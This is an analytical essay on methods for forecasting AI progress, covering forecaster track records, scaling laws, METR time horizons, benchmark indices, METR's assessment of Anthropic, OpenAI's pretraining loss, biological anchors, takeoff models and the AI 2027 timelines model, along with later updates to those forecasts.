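Errors that look small after a year can also grow. If a forecaster expects revenue to triple each year and it instead grows 4.8-fold each year, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about ten after five. The same forecaster could still have an excellent record on questions about next month.

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas, so a crowd's good average record does not guarantee a good forecast about AI.

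The kind of uncertainty may also be different. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that some long-range questions about AI, unlike a football match, could involve almost no chance. Someone who fully understood intelligence might already know whether AGI is within easy reach. Winning forecasting contests largely takes skill at weighing familiar kinds of evidence about familiar kinds of events. If so little depends on chance, that skill would be less useful than a correct theory of how AI works, though nobody yet knows who has one.

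A poor short-range record can count against a forecaster's longer-range predictions. Someone who expected AI to reach a score in 2030 that it reached in 2025 should doubt the model of progress behind that forecast and any later dates that depend on the same model. A good record is weaker evidence in favor of longer-range predictions, because it shows only that the forecaster's assumptions have held so far.

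The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Someone who starts out 50% confident in each group's probability should become 90% confident in the experts' if Bostrom does affirm it, but only 52% confident in the superforecasters' if he does not.

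## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters can rely less on judgement by measuring AI progress over several years and extending the trend. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended current trends was more accurate than the typical participant. But the method works only if the quantity being measured changes in a regular way for a long time. The main candidates are the prediction error of newly trained models, the length of tasks AI can complete, and an index that combines scores from many tests.

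### Scaling laws

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Researchers measure the results of pretraining by the "loss", also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 40% gives a loss of 0.92, and 100% would give zero. The model's loss is the average of these values over every token in a text kept out of its training data.

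A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that went into training. In its simplest form, with C for the amount of computation, it is:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−α)

L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, since no model could predict text perfectly. Researchers find a and α by fitting the curve to models of different sizes. Early studies of language models found α to be about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much computation removes 11% of the loss above L₀, and removing half of it takes about a million times as much. Because the loss falls slowly but regularly, a company can train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can also be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

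The curve shifts when training methods or data change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest training runs used only about 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than frontier models, so the proportions may differ at full scale. Extrapolating from computation alone would still have missed both gains. Forecasters often account for such gains by using "effective compute", training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, but Patel and Han's result suggests that many of those gains come from data.

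### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure that is easier for an employer to interpret than loss in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have an AI model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself spends on them.

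METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. The time people needed for a task also predicted well whether an AI would complete it. In early 2025, the best models completed almost all tasks that took people under four minutes and fewer than a tenth of those that took over about four hours.

The graph of these horizons has become one of the most influential pieces of evidence about AI timelines. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of the points on the graph.

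| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

If the horizon doubles every d months, then a horizon that starts at T₀ will after t months be:

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(t/d)

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in spring 2026, the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 111 times as long, or 6.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it would reach a month in about 48 months, in spring 2030. If it doubles every 4 months, it would take about 27 months, until summer 2028.

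The choice of success rate matters too, as does the starting model.

| Starting point | Months to 167 hours if d = 7 | Months to 167 hours if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours at 80% success (spring 2026) | 48 | 27 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 40 | 23 |
| 12 hours at 50% success (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 27 | 15 |

The formula also assumes that d stays constant. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the doublings to speed up eventually, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 27 months in the first row would become about 20.

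The more serious problem is that METR is running out of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. An estimate of 12 hours is therefore longer than most of the tasks METR could test directly, and a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change it a lot. METR added longer tasks in early 2026 and removed some flawed ones, but timing a skilled person on a month-long task is slow and expensive. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), acknowledged that measurement was becoming more difficult.

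### Single benchmarks and the Epoch index

Scores on a single benchmark are even harder to extrapolate, because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical problem is 1/(1 + e^−(A − D)), where A is the model's ability and D is the problem's difficulty. If ability grows by one unit every six months, the score follows an S-curve.

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
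|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

After six months, the score on this benchmark has risen three points, and a straight-line forecast predicts that it will take another seven and a half years to reach 50%. It actually takes another 18 months. At thirty months, after a gain of 23 points in half a year, the same method predicts a score of 96% six months later, when the true score will be 88%. By the end the gains are small again and progress seems to have stalled, although ability has grown at the same rate throughout.

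Forecasters who know about the S-curve can still get the speed wrong. Epoch AI read the written reasons in the AI Digest survey and found that some respondents expected the software repair score to rise quickly to about 90% because it was on the steep part of its curve, but it reached only 81%. The usual correction is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. On that scale the survey's hacking score rose by 2.1 over the year and the repair score by 0.5, so the S-curve explains only a small part of the hacking score's much larger gain in points. A few respondents ignored the ceiling and predicted a score on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, above 1.82, which METR's estimates imply is the theoretical maximum.

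Leading benchmarks also stop being useful quickly, often within two years of release according to Sarma and colleagues, and some of their questions leak into training data. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one index. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. The analysts assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, much as in the formula above, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores together. No model has to take every test, and the index can continue after a benchmark becomes useless as long as enough models have taken both that benchmark and its harder replacement.

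### How the extrapolations have done

Extrapolations of the trend in time horizons have mostly been too low. In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, that implies 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026, but METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. A doubling time of four months would have given about 7.5 hours, still too low but much closer. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new version, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

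Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the same change in four measures. Progress sped up on three of them (Epoch's own index, METR's horizon and a mathematics index) around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, followed a single straight line throughout. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that companies train for.

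The faster growth may also have been temporary. One contributor to the discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that companies had started with very little reinforcement learning and were quickly increasing it to the scale of pretraining. Once it reached that scale, the time horizon would return to its old rate of growth, and the speedup would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The best evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it points to faster growth.

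### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for such work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

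METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

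Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Most of the benchmarks Anthropic added are private, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's public ones. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, in which the AI works through many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's.

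Readers cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The assessment is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the data and was free to disagree, but weaker than an ordinary scientific paper.

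The acceleration is easier to establish than its cause. METR guesses that AI's help with research caused most of it, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI's help probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR also gives reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller than it looks. For example, progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

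Outside commentators have proposed that the data show a jump instead of a new rate of growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, with the same trend before and after. That explanation no longer fit once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched it quite well.

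Extrapolations depend heavily on whether the rate of progress has permanently changed or there was a single jump. Suppose Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the year after October 2025. If the new rate is permanent, it will have made 7.6 years' worth by October 2029. If progress jumped once and then returned to the old rate, it will have made 4.9. A jump followed by growth somewhat faster than the old rate would fall in between.

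The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI benefited from a year earlier, rather than from AI help accelerating research. On Epoch's public index, progress across the industry seemed to speed up about twofold in 2024, but that was OpenAI speeding up when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI help were now accelerating research on top of the effect of reasoning models, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to about four times its original rate, but each company has sped up only once.

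This explanation would also account for METR's lower figure for all developers, because OpenAI's acceleration falls inside METR's comparison period. It conflicts with METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, but METR could not publish its evidence for that judgement. The public data are good evidence that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI caused it.

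### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so the best way to follow progress is to measure how well models predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

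| Model or stage | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI plotted for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

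Ordinary scaling cannot explain such a break. If a company's computation grows by the same factor every year, the scaling law implies that the loss above L₀ shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each yearly drop should be smaller than the last. Either OpenAI's computation jumped or the company found much better methods or data.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that publicly known events explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing capacity it had already built. gw is not certain that this explanation is true, but thinks METR should have presented it as the default.

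OpenAI's figures fit the backlog explanation. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as METR's first line falls from late 2022 to February 2026. The base models OpenAI made in between therefore seem to have improved very little on this measure, so some later catching up was to be expected. If the explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the explanation will look much less plausible.

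A sevenfold change in the loss also may not mean a sevenfold change in ability. The test text is code, and Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining come from deciding how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better even if it has not improved as much at anything else. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

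The opposite discrepancy appeared in 2026, when the loss broke its trend but the combined indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. A model that predicts each token better may not score much higher on a benchmark if a weaker model can compensate by writing out more reasoning. METR says the research note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone settles the question, a forecaster who extrapolates the loss will expect far more progress over the next two years than one who extrapolates the indices.

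### The objection that benchmarks miss what matters

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against forecasting from benchmarks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because useful products and new ways of working lag far behind new methods. Benchmarks measure progress only in the methods. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Tests tend to cover the parts of a job that are easy to mark, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train for.

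Some of their opponents accept much of this. In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might still regularly fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and would not be one if strong AGI arrived soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether the present trend leads to strong AGI soon.

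Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and that prediction is now close to failing. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had matched professional forecasters on Metaculus's mixed questions. They had not yet clearly beaten the professionals, and few of the questions may have been the kind Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but it is hard to see why progress would stop exactly at the human level.

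Epoch AI makes a similar point about AI research. RE-Bench problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while researchers at an AI company work on many things at once in millions of lines of code. METR found the same gap at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described "signs of life".

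Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing horizons extrapolated from index scores with data OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as either.

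A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, they will reach any given length about 20 months later than benchmark horizons if the doubling time is four months, and about three years later if it is seven. The objection would then delay the forecasts by a fixed period. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecasts. But four months is a short period, and Naam's starting point was converted from index scores, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

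Forecasters would do best to extrapolate the horizon on real work directly, once companies have published a few years of data. Until then, benchmark trends seem to give a reasonable earliest date for what AI can do at work, but a poor central estimate.

### From the trend to superintelligence

Even a perfect extrapolation would give a forecaster only a number, such as a time horizon of 167 hours or a loss of 0.69, and no rule for inferring what kind of mind would produce it. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that none of these measures has a proper unit of ability. If someone's chance of beating you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two gains are equal in the statistical model, but nobody has shown that they are equal gains in mathematical ability. Lewis compares Epoch's index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement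 as a rise from 115 to 130. The time horizon has this problem even though it is in hours, because METR's method in effect converts a total score on its tasks into hours through an exponential function. If companies train their models for tasks like those in both measures, the index and the time horizon could also speed up together without being independent evidence of the same change.

A forecaster can choose a threshold anyway, but the date depends heavily on the choice. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches a work month after 27 months, a work year of 2,000 hours after 42, and a forty-year career of 80,000 hours after 63. If it doubles every seven months, it takes more than nine years to reach a career. Forecasters who think that AI able to do a month's work would soon improve itself into a superintelligence will choose the work month, while those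 who think the hardest discoveries take a lifetime of accumulated judgement will choose the career. METR's data cannot show which view is right, and an extrapolation to 80,000 hours goes thousands of times beyond the tasks anyone has tested.

METR's time-horizon scale stops working past 80,000 hours. METR defines a horizon by how long people take to complete a task, so the scale has no value for tasks that no person could complete, and a superintelligence should be able to do many of those. The loss has no such limit, but OpenAI learned only after training its model that a model with a loss of 0.76 could do groundbreaking mathematics. Forecasters could not have identified that value from the earlier points on the curve, and they can't identify the loss that would correspond to superintelligence from the current points either.

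## Models of how AI development will unfold

An extrapolated trend leaves out the causes of progress. An extrapolation of METR's time horizon continues at the same slope whether or not investors keep paying for larger training runs, and whether or not AI systems begin to do the research themselves. Forecasters who want to allow for such changes build a model. They decide what drives progress, estimate each driver, and calculate when AI will reach a given level. If events contradict the result, they can at least look for the assumption that failed.

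### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split the question of when transformative AI would arrive into two parts: how much computation it would take to train it, and when somebody could afford that much.

Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so Cotra estimated the computation required from biological comparisons, which she called anchors. The lowest anchor compares training an AI to a person growing up. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which makes about 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, counts the work of every nervous system since neurons first evolved, in case engineers have to repeat evolution's search. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which estimate the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size. That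 amount depends heavily on how long the network must work at a task before it gets feedback on its performance.

Cotra combined the weighted anchors into a probability distribution over the amount of computation needed for transformative AI. She then forecast how much computation a developer could afford each year, based on the price of computing, the money available and the efficiency of algorithms. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's amount. This chance reached 50% around 2050.

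The weakest input is the amount of computation required, because the weights on the anchors were a matter of judgement and no experiment could check them. The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest. If affordable computation grows threefold a year, after allowing for better algorithms, it takes 36 years to get from the lowest to the highest, compared with 17 years if it grows tenfold. An error in the growth rate can therefore also move the date by decades, though forecasters can measure that rate as they go.

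In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. She thought such an AI would need less training than one able to do everything.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's 2020 report "incredibly prescient". The report anticipated the present boom and popularised the idea of a time horizon, and Cotra has mostly proved right where contemporaries disputed its assumptions. But the article considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, since most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A model can evidently be right about what drives progress and still give a date that is wrong by decades.

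### When AI helps to improve AI

The 2020 calculation left out any help that AI might give to its own development. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). His full report, now on the website of Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, starts from an equation for the largest training run:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

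Effective compute is the product of the three quantities, so their growth rates add. If in one year software becomes twice as efficient, hardware gives 25% more operations per dollar and spending doubles, effective compute grows fivefold.

Davidson then estimated how much effective compute must grow to take AI from readily doing 20% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 2022, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. His best guess was 10,000-fold. If effective compute grew fivefold every year, that would take 5.7 years. The transition is faster in his simulation because AI takes over more research tasks as effective compute grows, which brings software and hardware improvements sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the transition takes about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

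The gap of 10,000 is as hard to check as Cotra's anchors. Kokotajlo suggested that people try other settings, such as a gap of 100 and an AGI requirement of 3×10²⁹ operations instead of the default 10³⁶.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades also depends on the returns to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work because the easiest improvements have already been made. When r is 1, it takes twice as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. In general, each doubling takes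 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 2.5 | 34% shorter | 17 months |

Davidson and Kokotajlo have each defended one of the two values above 1. Davidson's default was 1.25, half of what the empirical evidence suggested, and Kokotajlo preferred the full 2.5.

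No real loop could run forever. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also model how far software is from its ultimate limits and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued in detail against the general idea of an intelligence explosion driven by self-accelerating AI. Although he wasn't responding to Davidson's simulation, several of his objections also apply to it.

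Good ideas become harder to find. By 2014 the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. But this doesn't show that r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research, is below 1. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period, which implies an r of nearly 5 for chips. A feedback loop with such returns would speed up even though each advance required more research than the last.

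Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. The strength of this argument depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so a player whose rating rises by the same number of points each year multiplies those odds by a constant factor.

His point about bottlenecks is stronger. A process with several essential steps cannot go much faster than the slowest of them, and AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use scarce chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, and r was estimated from years in which both were growing, then the effective value of r is halved when AI multiplies the labour while the experiments stay fixed. Kokotajlo's value of 2.5 would fall to 1.25, which is still high enough for the loop to speed up, but a value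 of 1.25 would fall to 0.63, and the loop would fade. Both sides accept that research has diminishing returns, so the dispute depends on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The timelines model behind the scenario had two variants, with median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, put his own median at 2030 to allow for possible errors or omissions in the model.

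The blogger titotal reviewed the model's code in 2025 and found that its basic structure was hard to justify, that it had been tested very little against data, and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the program. The model allowed for each doubling of the time horizon to take 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many such doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The predicted date then depends more on the assumption that doublings get shorter than on any measurement of present AI.

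AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded some mistakes and rejected most of the criticism. It also defended using an imperfect model, arguing that some decisions require a guess about AGI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, has to make one because the cost comes early and the reward is spread over a career. This is a reasonable argument for guessing, but it doesn't show that the model makes the guess more accurate.

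Lifland moved his own median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. He moved it to 2035 in November 2025, after early results from the model's replacement, the AI Futures Model.

The new model has a loop like Davidson's. Growth in computing power and in the human workforce, among other inputs, determines effective compute. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its "research taste" is, its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better coding and taste speed up software research, which raises effective compute again. The model estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, at which point a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI alone than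 on the best human researchers working without it. After that comes AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything.

The amount of effective compute needed for an automated coder is the weakest input. The modellers first derived it from METR's time horizons, but they did not know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added estimates based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

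A simplified version of the uplift method, which anyone can check, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows how uncertain that date is.

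| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (roughly his lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 (average in an Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The low figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. The staff survey probably overstates the uplift. The modellers point out that exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than the level of uplift, but this is true only if people exaggerate by the same amount in every survey.

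The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the methods differ only in how they set one input to the same model. The authors' overall forecasts of when an automated coder would arrive, assuming nobody slows AI down, still differed a good deal.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
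|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Scoring the scenario

Forecasters can also write a detailed scenario, compare it with events as they happen, and stretch or compress the rest of its timeline to match. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) made this comparison for the scenario's first nine months and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

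Coding benchmark scores were among the measures that fell short of the scenario. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Growth in time horizons was harder to grade. It was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

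At 65% of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking all of 2027. The group then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group reached its overall grade of 65% by averaging across categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift, which is closer to AI's practical value, was only 17% of what was predicted. A reply pointed out that the companies' revenue, another sign of practical value, had since overtaken the scenario. Both points are sound, but uplift matters most to the forecast, because the rapid events in the scenario's second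 half depend on AI speeding up research.

By August 2026 the modellers judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. In November they concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of research, or uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift may really have gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year. But some of the swing may arise because uplift is hard to measure, since the group also lowered its estimate for early 2025 when it did the grading.

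### The surprise of November 2026

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speedup in November was at least that large.

The modellers inferred the 1.7, which nobody had measured directly, from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that perhaps 80% of the doubling was due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation turns METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4. If AI were responsible for only 40% of a doubling, its contribution would be 1.3.

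The low end of that range would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But METR's staff were not alone in seeing a large speedup. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameters and its structure, but they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no firm conclusion. They changed their forecasts anyway. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

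The group reached these dates by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in software research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
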